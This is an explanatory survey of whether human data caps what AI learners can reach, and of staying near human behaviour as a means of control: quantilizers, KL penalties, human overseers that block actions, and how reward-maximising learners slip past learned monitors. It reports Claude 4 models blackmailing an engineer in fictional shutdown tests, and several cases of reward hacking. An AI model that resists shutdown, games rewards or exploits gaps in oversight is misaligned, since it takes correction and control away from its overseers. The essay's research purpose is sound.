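In "Welcome to the Era of Experience", Silver and Sutton conclude that agents trained with methods centred on people "cannot go beyond existing human knowledge". Yet AlphaProof, their example of a program that did, first trained on about 100,000 formal proofs by mathematicians. It then generated about 100 million more by practising with a proof checker, and became the first program to win a medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad. So they object to stopping at human data, or to rewarding only what people already approve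 of, but they don't claim that starting from human data prevents an agent from going further.

*The Bitter Lesson* (Sutton, 2019) argues from the history of chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision. In these fields, researchers built their own knowledge into programs. This always helped at first, but progress then levelled off, and methods that made better use of growing computing power overtook those programs. The essay is mainly about knowledge built in by hand, and learning from a huge collection of examples is one of the general methods it recommends, so its argument doesn't straightforwardly count against human examples. But Sutton also wants agents that can make discoveries rather than contain the ones people have already made, and that does count against pre-training on human text.

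In 2026 both men started companies based on this view. Fortune (2026) reported in January that Silver had left Google DeepMind to found Ineffable Intelligence in London. In April the company raised $1.1 billion at a $5 billion valuation, in what a later Fortune article (2026) calls the largest seed investment ever in Europe. The British government's investment fund, Sovereign AI (2026), also backed it. In a statement published by NVIDIA, Silver said that researchers had largely solved the easier problem of building systems that know what people know, and that systems that discover new knowledge need a very different approach. Huang and Lin, two of the company's investors, describe the plan in *Partnering with Ineffable Intelligence* as "No pre-training. No imitation," which rules out even the initial training on human examples that AlphaProof had.

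Sutton left the AI company Keen in July to start his own laboratory (Constantin, 2026, *Richard Sutton leaves Carmack to start his own AI lab*). The lab, Oak Lab, aims to build agents that keep learning from their own experience instead of from people, according to Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*.

### Can a copy outperform the people it copies?

A policy that imitates people can outperform them if they make different mistakes. Suppose many people try the forty-choice lock, and each makes every choice correctly 90 per cent of the time. They then open it about once in 68 tries. A policy that reproduces the frequencies of their actions does no better, but one that always takes the most common recorded action opens the lock every time, because the right action is the most common one at all 40 steps. This works even if none of the recorded attempts succeeded.

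Averaging doesn't remove mistakes that most people share, such as the mistaken beliefs about physics that people held 5,000 years ago. If 60 per cent of the demonstrators make the same wrong choice at one step, a policy that takes the most common action always fails there, while a policy that picks each action as often as the demonstrators did gets past it 40 per cent of the time.

In practice the gain from averaging varies. *What RL Brings to Reasoning* (Zhang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) compared two ways of choosing tokens from base models on the 30 problems of AIME 2024. A 4-billion-parameter model scored 10 per cent when it sampled tokens according to their probabilities, and 16.7 per cent when it always took the most likely one. An 8-billion-parameter model scored 20 per cent either way. In games, copies of human play have mostly been weaker than the players they learned from. AlphaStar's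 copy, for example, probably ranked in the lower half of those players.

Paul Christiano, who led the backflip experiments, has suggested giving the human demonstrator help from AI, which would get around the limit even if a learner never outperforms the demonstrator it imitates. *AlphaGo Zero and Capability Amplification* (2017) describes a person who answers hard questions with the help of several copies of the current AI system. The system then learns to imitate the person and the helpers together, and copies of the improved system help in the next round. AlphaGo Zero has the same structure, with search in place of the helpers.

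Suppose the system can initially do what a person can do in one hour, and the person spends an hour directing ten copies of it. Their joint answer contains up to 11 hours of work. If the system learns to produce such answers by itself, the next round's answer contains up to $1 + 10 \times 11 = 111$ hours of work, and the one after that up to 1,111. Reaching these totals requires that the question splits into parts the copies can work on separately, that the person can combine their answers, and that the system loses nothing in learning to imitate the result. The system also imitates any mistake that survives the previous round. These totals are therefore upper limits, but even a small part of the gain would take the system beyond what an unaided person could demonstrate in an hour.

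### Does reinforcement learning stay near its starting point?

In Go, a learner that starts from human examples can practice its way to far above human level, as AlphaGo Master did. Whether human examples limit what language models can reach has been harder to settle.

In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs beyond the Base Model?*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) compared models before and after reinforcement learning with automatically checked answers. The trained models did better with one attempt per problem, but with many attempts their base models caught up and sometimes solved more problems. Yue and colleagues concluded that current methods mainly help a model find solutions it could already reach.

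Liu, Diao and colleagues (2025) came to the opposite conclusion in *ProRL*. They trained a model for much longer than usual, on a wider range of tasks, and found that it learned to solve some problems that its base model had failed even with extensive sampling.

Du, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?*, provide evidence from small models for a ceiling on what a learner can reach. They took 29 school mathematics problems that a 1.5-billion-parameter model got wrong before reinforcement learning and right afterwards. The base model solved all 29 when given 64 attempts at each. This was an easy test, because the problems were chosen as ones the base model got wrong when it always took the most likely token, and when it sampled instead, it solved them 23.5 per cent of the time on a single attempt. A short period of training mostly taught another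 small model to present its answers in the required format. A further 2,000 steps raised its accuracy, measured without regard to format, from 30 to 40.8 per cent, so longer training did improve its reasoning.

Zhang and colleagues examined which decisions reinforcement learning changes. They compared a 4-billion-parameter base model with a version trained by reinforcement learning on 120 competition problems. They also built a hybrid in which the base model wrote the answer, but wherever the two models disagreed about the most likely next token, the hybrid used the trained model's choice. These replacements made up about 4 per cent of tokens. The table gives the percentage of problems solved at least once.

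| Attempts per problem | Base model | After reinforcement learning | Hybrid |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10.3 | 19.8 | 19.0 |
| 16 | 31.0 | 39.4 | 41.7 |
| 64 | 43.3 | 51.9 | 54.7 |
| 128 | 52.5 | 57.1 | 61.0 |
| 256 | 61.6 | 61.4 | 67.5 |

The base model catches up with the trained model at 256 attempts, as Yue and colleagues would predict. The hybrid still solves more problems than the trained model, so the trained model's choices are more useful than its own score at 256 attempts suggests. The hybrid's lead over the base model is less certain, because the 95 per cent confidence interval runs from −0.3 to 10.7 percentage points. Zhang and colleagues say their results do not establish that reinforcement learning created reasoning paths unavailable to the base model.

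The replacements do show how much a few changes can matter. In the main run of 16 attempts per problem, they nearly doubled the average length of an answer, from 3,248 to 6,217 tokens. The first replacement was always the word "Alright", and forcing the base model to begin with it recovered 35 per cent of the gain from reinforcement learning. Adding other words by rule hurt performance. For example, forcing the model to write "Wait" where the trained model tends to pause lowered its score from 10 to 4.5 per cent. A policy can therefore differ from its starting point in only a few tokens and still produce very different answers, if it makes the right changes in the right places.

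### Why the score at many attempts can fall

Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026) argue in *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* that a drop in pass@256 is weak evidence of a limit on what the model can learn, because ordinary training tends to lower this score even when the model is learning something new.

Training usually makes about eight attempts at each problem. If one of the eight succeeds, the estimated success rate is 12.5 per cent, and a model with that rate would fail 256 times in a row with a probability of only about $1.4 \times 10^{-15}$. More training on that problem can make success more reliable but can hardly raise pass@256, which is already close to 1. It also further concentrates the model on the solutions it already produces most often, which can eliminate rare solutions to other problems.

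Chen and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter mathematics model for 20 epochs on about 7,500 problems. Between epochs 5 and 20, average pass@1 on two harder test sets went from 37.3 to 37.7 per cent, while pass@256 fell from 75.2 to 70.6 per cent.

The base model failed 265 test problems in all 256 attempts at each. After two training passes, the model solved 70 of them at least once in 256 attempts. By the end of training, it solved only 38 of them and could no longer solve 152 problems that the base model could.

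The 70 newly solved problems are weaker evidence than they look. The model solved 43 of them only once. If training had changed nothing, a single success in 512 attempts would be as likely to come in the 256 before training as in the 256 after. Only three of the 70 problems had five or more successes. If an unchanged model succeeded five times, there would be about a 3 per cent chance that all five came after training, and with 976 test problems this could happen a few times by luck.

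Better evidence comes from an intervention by Chen and colleagues, who trained the model only on problems where all eight of its attempts had failed. Comparing those attempts with one another would teach the model nothing, so they gave every wrong answer a reward of −1, which pushes the model away from those answers and towards others. This raised pass@256 above the base model's level on the two harder test sets. Training only on problems with more successes tended to lower it.

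A refined version of this method, which gives the most weight to problems with few successes, reached 63.3 per cent on AIME 2025 with 256 attempts, compared with 53.3 per cent for the base model and 46.7 per cent for standard reinforcement learning. The test has only 30 problems, so the gain over the base model is three problems, and each training method was run only once. The case that standard training loses abilities the base model had is stronger than the case that training adds much.

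### Impossible or merely rare

Much of this dispute depends on what it means for a base model to be unable to solve a problem. *The Invisible Leash* (Wu, Xuan and colleagues, 2025) stresses that reinforcement learning from a model's own attempts can't reinforce an answer that has zero probability. But a language model normally gives every token some probability, however small, so a base model could in principle produce any proof, or any nonsense. If that counted as being able to solve a problem, training could never add to the problems a model can solve.

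A model that fails every attempt at a problem may still be able to solve it occasionally. After 256 failures, a success rate of up to about 1.2 per cent is still plausible at the 95 per cent confidence level. Zhang and colleagues and Chen and colleagues also both sampled attempts with a common setting that discards the least likely tokens, which together hold roughly 5 per cent of the probability at each step. Some answers therefore could not appear in the test, even though the model gives them a nonzero probability.

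Training may find a solution that is too rare to sample whole if it can learn the parts separately. Suppose that a proof needs ten unusual steps and that the base model takes each with a probability of 5 per cent. It would produce all ten about once in ten trillion attempts. If easier problems each need one of these steps, the model can learn the steps one at a time. Once it takes each step 90 per cent of the time, it completes the proof in 35 per cent of attempts, even though training has only changed the probabilities of steps it could already take. If no easier problem rewards the steps separately, the model has almost no successes to learn from, as with the forty-choice lock.

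### New strategies from familiar steps

In *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training*, Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe (2026) tested whether reinforcement learning can combine steps in this way. They invented a small language with rules for replacing strings of letters, so that they knew exactly what was in the pre-training data and could check every step the model wrote.

The pre-training data consisted of chains of single replacements. The task was to reduce a string to one letter in at most 256 tokens. On harder problems, writing out every replacement would exceed the limit, so the model had to find shortcuts that the pre-training data didn't contain. For example, if one rule turns "ae" into "c" and another turns "bc" into "a", the model can turn "bae" directly into "a".

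The base model solved none of the 32 problems at the two hardest levels with 1,024 attempts. After reinforcement learning, it could solve problems at these levels within 16 attempts, even though it had practised only on the three easier levels. The shortcuts began to spread after about 5,000 training iterations, and the model increasingly reused those it had already found.

A model trained to copy its own successful attempts improved faster at first and then levelled off. It also learned many invalid steps, because a successful attempt can contain one that happens to do no harm. Reinforcement learning compares successes with failures, so it discourages steps that are more common in the failures.

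Shortcuts emerged reliably only when the pre-training data often contained several reductions in a row. In a control experiment where the data had about as many reductions but fewer in succession, the model did much worse. What the base model had learned therefore affected which new strategies it could develop, even though the data contained none of them.

Abdulsalam and colleagues repeated the test with Qwen3-4B, a model pre-trained on ordinary text, by having it simplify logic circuits. They first taught it to remove one component at a time. At four levels of difficulty where this method took too many tokens, the model rarely succeeded before reinforcement learning, even in 1,024 attempts. Afterward, it solved 27, 20, 6 and 4 of the 40 circuits at each level within 16 attempts, and every success used at least one valid shortcut. On 7 of the 9 circuits where the researchers checked for it,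 the model also correctly applied a shortcut that training had never required.

This is the clearest evidence that reinforcement learning can build strategies that are practically absent from the base model. Its main weakness is that the problems were hard because of the token limit, and with more tokens the base model might have solved some of them by a longer method. The experiments therefore show that a model can learn new, shorter procedures, but not that it can solve problems that need a new idea.

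Results from Sun and colleagues on an invented programming language and from Szot and colleagues on coding problems support the same conclusion. In both studies, a model learned to solve some problems that it had failed in every sampled attempt before training.

### Examples that raise the limit

More examples may help a model get past the limit of what it can find for itself. In *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026) first let a model make 256 attempts at each training problem. They picked ten problems it rarely solved and ten it failed to solve, and fine-tuned it on a teacher's worked solutions to these. They then trained it with reinforcement learning on suitably difficult problems, and repeated the whole cycle three times with new attempts each time.

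On average across five models and three mathematics tests, pass@256 rose by 9.8 percentage points over the base models, while ordinary reinforcement learning lowered it by 0.5. Contrary to the ceiling argument, this shows that a few well-chosen examples can help a model solve more problems. It doesn't show that reinforcement learning alone can extend what a model can solve, because the teacher added information from outside. POPE similarly started the model's practice from the openings of human solutions.

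### Mathematics beyond the human record

The results hardest to reconcile with the ceiling argument come from mathematics in 2026. On 6 October, OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts written by an unreleased model, with solutions to or progress on 372 problems (Retraction Watch, 2026, *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts*). It withdrew three of the manuscripts a day later because of a sign error. According to *New Math from OpenAI* (Mowshowitz, 2026), the company had given the model about 4,000 problems, mostly with a single prompt each. People chose the problems, but for most of them nobody guided the search for a solution.

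*Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2* (Maier, 2026) describes an AI-generated proof that OpenAI released in November. According to the proof, the number of operations needed to multiply two large $n$-by-$n$ tables of numbers grows as about $n^{2.25}$, and no method can do better. Decades of human work had brought the exponent down from 3 to about 2.37, and many researchers expected the true value to be 2. A system that only echoed human opinion would have been more likely to repeat that expectation than to disprove it.

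These systems were built on human text and proved results that no person had proved, so a human starting point does not confine a learner to existing human knowledge. Silver and Sutton could still be right that imitation alone is not enough, because we can't tell from the results how much of this success came from pre-training and how much from practice with rewards. Many of the new theorems may have been proved by combining human methods in new ways, which could be taken as evidence of a limit. But much human mathematics is also done this way, and the experiments with invented languages suggest that a learner can achieve a lot by combining familiar steps.

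The mathematical results are weak evidence about the limit that human judges impose, because whether a proof is correct doesn't depend on a reader's opinion. A model can therefore earn reward for an argument that no expert would have expected to work. Where the reward is an expert's opinion of a plan, a model may still learn only what the expert can recognize as good.

### Would a learner without human data go further?

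A learner might exceed every human and still do worse than it would have done without human examples. The mathematics of 2026 does not rule out this weaker form of the ceiling argument. Human examples might lead a learner towards good methods and make it so unlikely to choose better ones that it never tries them. Silver and Sutton suspect that human language is one such case, because more efficient ways of thinking surely exist and a program might discover them through experience.

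The direct evidence is mixed. The learner without human games did better in Go, where the programs also differed in other ways, and far worse in StarCraft. No comparable test exists for language models, since even DeepSeek-R1-Zero began with pre-training on human text. A fair test would give two learners the same design and computing power, provide human data to only one, and train both until they stop improving.

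Such a test would also need to specify which human contributions it removes. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (Yang, Fu and colleagues, 2026) ranks training systems on five levels according to what people must keep providing. At the lowest level, people judge each attempt. At higher levels, reusable checks replace their judgements, and then the system generates its own tasks and environments. At the highest level, the learner, its rewards and its tasks develop together. Yang and colleagues point out that the ranking does not measure how much human knowledge went into a system beforehand, so a system could rank near the top and still depend on pre-training.

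Ineffable Intelligence intends to do without that as well, so its learner will face the full exploration problem. Huang and Lin write that it will learn "in a world built to teach it". Somebody has to build that world, with early tasks that a beginner can sometimes complete and later ones that stay within reach as it improves. Self-play provides such tasks in Go. For science or language, people would have to design them, and their ideas about what is worth learning could influence the learner through its environment instead of through examples.

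## Staying close to human behaviour as a means of control

A learner that stays near human behaviour may give up some capability, but it may also be easier to control. The argument for this has three premises:

1. People very rarely do catastrophic things.
2. A system that copies people will not deliberately do what they would not do.
3. Later reinforcement learning can improve the copy and still keep it close enough to people that catastrophes stay rare.

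Paul Christiano has argued that a model trained to imitate won't deliberately take actions that the demonstrator wouldn't, whereas one trained on human feedback may find very creative ways of earning reward, some of them harmful. Imitation doesn't involve the search through which reinforcement learning can find and exploit mistakes in the reward.

The argument is about harm that a system deliberately seeks out because it increases reward. A system that copies humans can still cause harm as small errors accumulate. The argument also depends on what "close" means, which researchers have defined in two main ways.

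### Choosing at random from the best human actions

Jessica Taylor, then at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposed a decision rule called a quantilizer. As MIRI's *New paper* (2015) explains, a program that only maximises its stock-market profits has no reason to avoid causing a crash. A quantilizer starts from a distribution of actions, such as those a person might take, ranks them by expected score and picks at random from the best fraction $q$. With $q = 1$ it imitates the person, and as $q$ approaches zero its choice approaches the highest-scoring action that a person might take.

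If $D(a)$ is the probability that a person takes action $a$, the quantilizer takes it with probability

$$Q(a) \le \frac{D(a)}{q}.$$

A quantilizer makes no action more than $1/q$ times as likely as it is under human behaviour, so its expected harm is at most $1/q$ times the harm people would cause. If people cause some disaster one time in a million, a quantilizer with $q = 0.01$ causes it at most one time in 10,000. The designer does not have to know which actions are harmful, or even what the disaster would be.

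The guarantee covers a single choice. If a disaster requires three particular actions in a row, and a person would take each of them one time in 100, people cause it one time in a million. But if all three actions score well, a quantilizer with $q = 0.01$ that chooses afresh at each step can take each one every time, which makes the disaster certain. In general, choosing afresh over $H$ steps can multiply the probability of a disaster by up to $(1/q)^H$, which is a million in this example.

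Ranking whole sequences of actions and choosing once brings the limit on the chance of disaster back to one in 10,000. *Quantilal control for finite MDPs* extends the idea from single actions to whole policies, under an assumption about how the unknown costs arise, and gives an efficient algorithm for environments with finitely many states. Even then, the risk accumulates over many separate tasks. At one in 10,000 per task, the chance of at least one disaster in 10,000 tasks is 63 per cent, compared with 1 per cent for people doing the same tasks.

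*How useful is quantilization for mitigating specification-gaming?* (Carey, 2019) shows that the quantilizer's guarantee applies only when what the designer's stated reward leaves out is mostly harm. If the missing part can also be a large benefit, either plain imitation or plain maximisation has a better guarantee.

Carey also tested quantilizers on three tasks with flawed rewards. In one, a simulated hopping robot earned reward for leaning forward, and a reinforcement learner leaned until it fell over. In another, a pinball player trapped the ball between two bumpers and let it bounce there indefinitely. Quantilizers trained on human play did better than the reinforcement learners at the designer's intended goal on all three tasks. But they clearly beat plain imitation only on the hopping task, and did somewhat worse than imitation on the other two. The experiments therefore support staying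 close to human behaviour more strongly than they support using quantilizers to improve on it.

### Penalties for moving away from the copy

For language models, developers instead use a penalty based on the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. The penalty limits the average of $\log(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$, whereas a quantilizer limits the largest value of $\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}}$. The probability of a rare event can therefore grow much more under a KL penalty than under a quantilizer.

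The most extreme case is a policy that spends its whole allowance on one event. If the event has probability $\varepsilon$ under the reference policy and $p$ under the new one, the divergence is at least

$$p \log\frac{p}{\varepsilon} + (1-p)\log\frac{1-p}{1-\varepsilon}.$$

The unit is the nat, which comes from using natural logarithms. The limits below are for an event that the reference policy produces one time in a million.

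| KL budget, in nats | Highest possible chance of the event |
|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.16% |
| 0.1 | 1.2% |
| 1 | 9.5% |
| 4.6 | 38% |
| 13.8 | 100% |

A quantilizer with $q = 0.01$ diverges from human behaviour by 4.6 nats and keeps the chance of the event at or below 0.01 per cent. A policy constrained only to stay within the same KL divergence can raise that chance to 38 per cent. A limit on KL divergence is therefore a weak guarantee against rare disasters unless the limit is very small.

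In practice, developers usually set a price $\beta$ for divergence instead of a fixed budget. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (2022) gives the policy that results if training succeeds completely. With the price written out, it is

$$\pi^*(x) = \frac{1}{Z}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(x)\,e^{R(x)/\beta},$$

where $x$ is a whole answer and $Z$ makes the probabilities add up to 1. Suppose that a one-in-a-million answer exploits a mistake in the reward and scores 1, while every other answer scores 0. With $\beta = 0.1$, the trained policy gives the bad answer 2.2 per cent of the time. With $\beta = 0.05$, it gives it 99.8 per cent of the time. The same price can be safe or useless, depending on how large the mistake in the reward is, which the designer doesn't know.

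Other measures of distance can be worse than KL divergence. Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024), in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, consider total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that two policies give to any event. A limit of 0.1 would let a learner spend 10 per cent of its time on something that people never do. A KL limit at least rules out any event to which the reference policy gives zero probability.

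### Copies of people with faults

All these bounds are multiples of the human rate of harm, so they are useful only if that rate is low enough. If people make a dangerous mistake one time in 1,000, a quantilizer with $q = 0.01$ may make it as often as one time in ten.

It is also unclear which people a language model copies. Pre-training text includes fiction about machines that turn on their makers, and a model that has learned to continue such stories may act like the machines in them.

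This seems to have happened with Claude, Anthropic's language model. In fictional tests, Claude 4 models sometimes blackmailed an engineer to avoid being shut down. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) attributes most of this behaviour to safety training that consisted almost entirely of ordinary conversations. When the model had tools and a goal, it therefore fell back on what pre-training had taught it about how an AI behaves in a dramatic story. Two findings support this explanation. The model misbehaved more when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude, and further training on invented stories about well-behaved AIs reduced the misbehaviour, even though the stories did not resemble the tests.

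To reduce misbehaviour, Kutasov and colleagues fine-tuned a model on about 10,000 transcripts in which an assistant faced situations like those in the tests and did not misbehave. The rate of misbehaviour fell only from 22 to 15 per cent. When the transcripts also showed the assistant reasoning about its values, it fell to about 3 per cent. But training on cases like the tests did not reduce misbehaviour in separate automated audits. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which had such training, almost never blackmailed anyone in the tests, but in situations unlike its training it misbehaved far more often than a later model, Claude Opus 4.5.

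Another set of examples, in which a user faced an ethical dilemma and the assistant gave advice, generalised better. After training on 3 million tokens of these conversations, the model did as well on the tests as it did after training on about 28 times as much text resembling the tests, and it did better in the audits.

Claude wrote most of these examples, following instructions from people, so the experiments are about copying good behaviour in general rather than copying humans. They are still evidence against assuming that a copy won't do something because the demonstrator never does it. A model can learn to repeat the right action in familiar cases without learning why the demonstrator chose it. Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026), in *Model Spec Midtraining*, found that two models with identical fine-tuning on good behaviour can adopt different values, depending on which documents about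 their intended character they were trained on beforehand.

### Why a copy is a weaker anchor than a person

Developers measure how far a policy has moved from a model of human behaviour, because nobody can compute how far it has moved from the behaviour of a real person. Cohen and colleagues show that staying close to the model is a much weaker constraint than staying close to the person.

Part of the problem is that KL divergence is asymmetric. Training a copy to predict people makes $D_{KL}(\text{person} \,\|\, \text{copy})$ small, so the copy gives a reasonable probability to everything that people do. It does not ensure that the copy gives almost no probability to what they never do. Suppose that a person never takes some action and the copy gives it a probability of 0.5 per cent. This adds only 0.005 nats to the divergence that training measures. A policy identical to the copy has no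 divergence from the copy, but the divergence that matters for safety, $D_{KL}(\text{policy} \,\|\, \text{person})$, is infinite because the policy sometimes does what the person never would.

Reinforcement learning can then enlarge these small errors. A good predictor should be uncertain about what a person would do in a situation it has never seen, so it gives some probability to many actions that the person would refuse. If one of those actions earns a high reward, the learner has an incentive to seek out the situation and take the action.

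Cohen and colleagues prove a version of this for an ideal imitator, which predicts a person's behaviour by weighing every computable explanation of it, with more weight on those that take less code. One explanation is that the person will carry on as usual, and another is that they will do so only until some new kind of event, then do whatever maximises the reward. Past data can't rule out the switch, because both explanations fit the data equally well. If describing the event and the switch takes 20 extra bits of code, the second explanation gets about a millionth of the weight of the first. A learner can then wait for the event and maximise reward from that point on, with a total divergence from the imitator of about 14 nats. This total doesn't grow with time, because once the switch has happened, the imitator predicts that the reward-maximising behaviour will continue.

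More data barely helps, because even as some events become familiar, simple events that have never happened before keep occurring. Cohen and colleagues compare this with driverless cars, which still encounter unprecedented road conditions after enormous amounts of driving.

No real system is an ideal imitator, so the researchers also ran an experiment with Mixtral, an open language model. A learner based on Mixtral played a teacher in a written conversation, and an unmodified copy played the student. The reward was how positive the student's replies sounded. Each conversation had 256 tokens, and they limited the teacher's total divergence from the original model to 10 or 20 nats.

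With a limit of 20 nats, the teacher learned to say nothing. The student then said nothing either, and the scoring program rated its empty replies as neutral, which earned half the maximum reward. The teacher used most of its 20 nats on the first few silences. After those, the original model also predicted silence, so continuing used almost none. With a limit of 10 nats, the teacher did the same less reliably. When another language model compared transcripts, it chose the original model's teaching over the 10-nat teacher's in 85 per cent of cases and over the 20-nat teacher's in 89 per cent.

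If a policy always does something that another policy does with probability $p$, its divergence from that other policy is $\log(1/p)$, so 10 nats corresponds to always doing something the other policy does in about one conversation in 22,000. Cohen and colleagues doubt that a teacher repeatedly ignores a student in even one in 22,000 real conversations. If they are right, the learner was further from people than from the copy, as the theory predicts.

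The experiment also shows why a low average divergence per token can mislead. Longer conversations with the same total budget had less divergence per token, but the teacher was silent for at least as large a share of the time. Even an average of 0.01 nats per token adds up to 10 nats over a 1,000-token answer.

The experiment shows that a learner can steer a model that imitates human writing towards unhuman behaviour on a modest budget. The failure here was silence, which is harmless, and the experiment did not test whether the highest-scoring behaviour is usually simple.

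### Asking a person when the copy is unsure

If the trouble comes from the copy's guesses about unfamiliar situations, the copy could ask the person instead of guessing. Cohen and colleagues suggest an imitator that considers several plausible explanations of the person's behaviour and gives each action the lowest probability that any of them gives it. Suppose that, at a fork in the road, one explanation gives "left" 60 per cent and "right" 40, and another gives 70 and 30. The imitator then goes left 60 per cent of the time, goes right 30 per cent of the time, and asks the person the remaining 10 per cent of the time.

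If the imitator's candidate explanations include the true one, it never gives an action a higher probability than the person does. A policy that stays within a given KL divergence of this imitator therefore also stays within that divergence of the person. The policy cannot take an action that the person would never take, even in new situations.

The imitator needs a person available to answer its requests. These become rarer, and even over an unlimited time the chance of asking exceeds, say, 10 per cent at only finitely many steps. Nobody yet knows how to compute such an imitator for a realistic task. Comparing the predictions of several networks could approximate it, but Cohen and colleagues hesitate to recommend this where a mistake could be catastrophic.

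Cohen and Hutter had proposed a related agent in 2020, which seeks reward instead of imitating. It considers a set of plausible models of the world, chooses the policy that does best under the worst of them, and can hand any decision to a mentor, who may be a person. They proved that, under certain assumptions, a sufficiently pessimistic agent very probably avoids causing any kind of event that has never happened before. It also eventually performs at least as well as the mentor, while deferring to the mentor less and less.

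This agent is safer because it explores less. It tends to avoid untried actions, since any of them might be disastrous under at least one plausible model, and it learns about new actions mainly by watching the mentor. If the mentor never tries an action, the agent may never find out how good it is. The mentor therefore has to explore the actions that the agent avoids.

Current language models can defer in a cruder way, by quitting a task. In *Check Yourself Before You Wreck Yourself* (2025), researchers explicitly allowed language-model agents to quit when a task seemed risky or ambiguous, which made them substantially safer and hardly reduced their helpfulness. Most of the agents needed specific instructions before they would quit. Quitting has none of the guarantees of Cohen and Hutter's agent, because the model itself decides what looks risky.

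### Blocking only the catastrophic actions

Keeping a learner close to human behaviour restricts everything it does to prevent a small part of it. A person could instead watch the learner and block only the catastrophic actions, replacing each with a safe one. Unlike an emergency stop, this lets the learner continue practising.

In an early test, Saunders, Sastry and colleagues (2017, *Trial without Error*) classed certain events in three Atari games as catastrophes, such as the player shooting its own defensive barriers in *Space Invaders*. For the first 4.5 hours of training, one of the researchers watched every frame and blocked any action about to cause a catastrophe. A network called the Blocker then learned to imitate these decisions and took over for the remaining 12 to 24 hours.

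With oversight, learners caused no catastrophes in *Pong* or *Space Invaders* and still became good at the games, while learners without it caused more than 10,000 in each game. When catastrophes carried a large penalty but were not blocked, the learner never entirely stopped causing them. In *Pong*, it had to cause one from time to time to relearn how bad it was. Even after it had mastered the game, its chance of attempting a catastrophic action in a dangerous position varied between one in a billion and 30 per cent.

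In *Road Runner*, the Blocker failed. The catastrophe was dying on the first level, but a player could score more points by dying at the right moment and repeating the level than by going on. The Blocker prevented this at first, but after 16 million frames the learner had learned to wait to be killed in the top right corner of the screen, a position unlike those in the Blocker's training data. Its death rate rose almost to that of a learner with no oversight. The researchers spent 20 minutes correcting mistakes in the labels and retrained the Blocker, which cut the rate by a factor of 20 but not to zero.

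Cohen and colleagues' teacher failed in much the same way seven years later. In both cases, a network had learned limits from people, and an agent trained to maximise reward found a situation where the network was wrong. The Blocker imitated a person's judgement rather than their actions, but this did not prevent the failure.

Saunders and colleagues also calculated the human time required as

$$C = t \times \rho \times N,$$

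where $t$ is the time a person needs to judge one frame, $N$ is the number of catastrophes the Blocker must see, and $\rho$ is the number of frames per catastrophe. For *Pong*, 0.8 seconds, 166 frames and 120 catastrophes come to about four hours. A learner that already avoided most catastrophes would attempt one only every 100,000 frames, and the same training data would take 110 days to collect. Starting from a good copy of human behaviour makes practice safer, but it also deprives the Blocker of examples.

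### Thirty minutes of human driving

Driving is a more realistic test of staying close to human behaviour, because a car has to behave as other drivers expect. Policies that learn only by driving among copies of themselves can develop conventions that don't work with human drivers.

Cornelisse, Hunt and colleagues (2026), in *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data*, measured how much human data it takes to prevent this. They first trained one policy to imitate a small amount of recorded driving. They then trained a second policy from scratch in simulation, with copies of it controlling all the other road users. The second policy received a reward of 1 for reaching its destination and −1 for a collision or for leaving the road, plus a penalty for diverging from the first policy. Training ran for 20 billion steps, equivalent to about 60 years of driving, and took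 15 hours on one consumer graphics card.

The table gives results in 10,000 new scenes, where the other road users repeated their recorded movements. The last row shows a strong imitation method that was fine-tuned in simulation but never trained by self-play.

| Human driving data | At-fault collisions | Left the road | Reached the goal safely |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.1% | 0.6% | 96.7% |
| 10 minutes | 1.4% | 1.4% | 94.1% |
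| 30 minutes | 0.7% | 1.4% | 96.8% |
| 3 hours | 0.6% | 1.2% | 97.3% |
| 30 hours | 0.8% | 1.1% | 97.6% |
| 52 days, imitation | 1.6% | 1.1% | 65.4% |

Half an hour of human data cut at-fault collisions by two thirds, and more data reduced them little further. The remaining collisions were also milder: 2 per cent happened at more than 15 miles per hour with the penalty, compared with 23 per cent without it. The policy kept larger distances, gave way at junctions and drove more slowly, taking an average of 64 steps per trip instead of 38. But it left the road about twice as often as the policy without human data.

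The imitation method resembled human driving most closely on a standard measure of realism, but it had more than twice as many at-fault collisions as the policy with 30 minutes of data. In this test, human-like behaviour helped most when combined with a reward that directly penalised crashes.

These results show that a little human data can steer a learner towards human conventions, but not that staying close to human behaviour prevents rare disasters. The recorded drivers could not react to the car, and in the 200 hardest scenes, policies with the penalty caused collisions 2.1 to 2.8 per cent of the time. The penalty also measures divergence from the clone to the policy, $D_{KL}(\text{clone} \,\|\, \pi)$, the reverse of the usual direction for language models, so it mainly penalises a policy for rarely doing what people commonly do. At a divergence of 1 nat, the policy could take an action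 63 per cent of the time even if the clone takes it one time in a million, compared with 9.5 per cent under the usual penalty.

### The price in capability

All of these bounds limit rare discoveries as much as equally rare disasters, so a tighter bound leaves the learner less room to improve on people. If people find a particular proof one time in a million, a quantilizer with $q = 0.01$ finds it at most one time in 10,000. A KL budget of 13.8 nats would allow the learner to find the proof every time, but it would also allow the learner to cause a one-in-a-million disaster every time.

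*Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) expresses this trade-off as an equation. When training with a KL penalty reaches its optimum, the gain in average reward is

$$\beta\,\big[D_{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}) + D_{KL}(\pi_{\text{ref}} \,\|\, \pi)\big].$$

For example, if the base model succeeds 10 per cent of the time and $\beta$ is 0.5, the optimal policy succeeds 45 per cent of the time. A higher success rate requires a lower $\beta$, which lets the policy move further from the base model.

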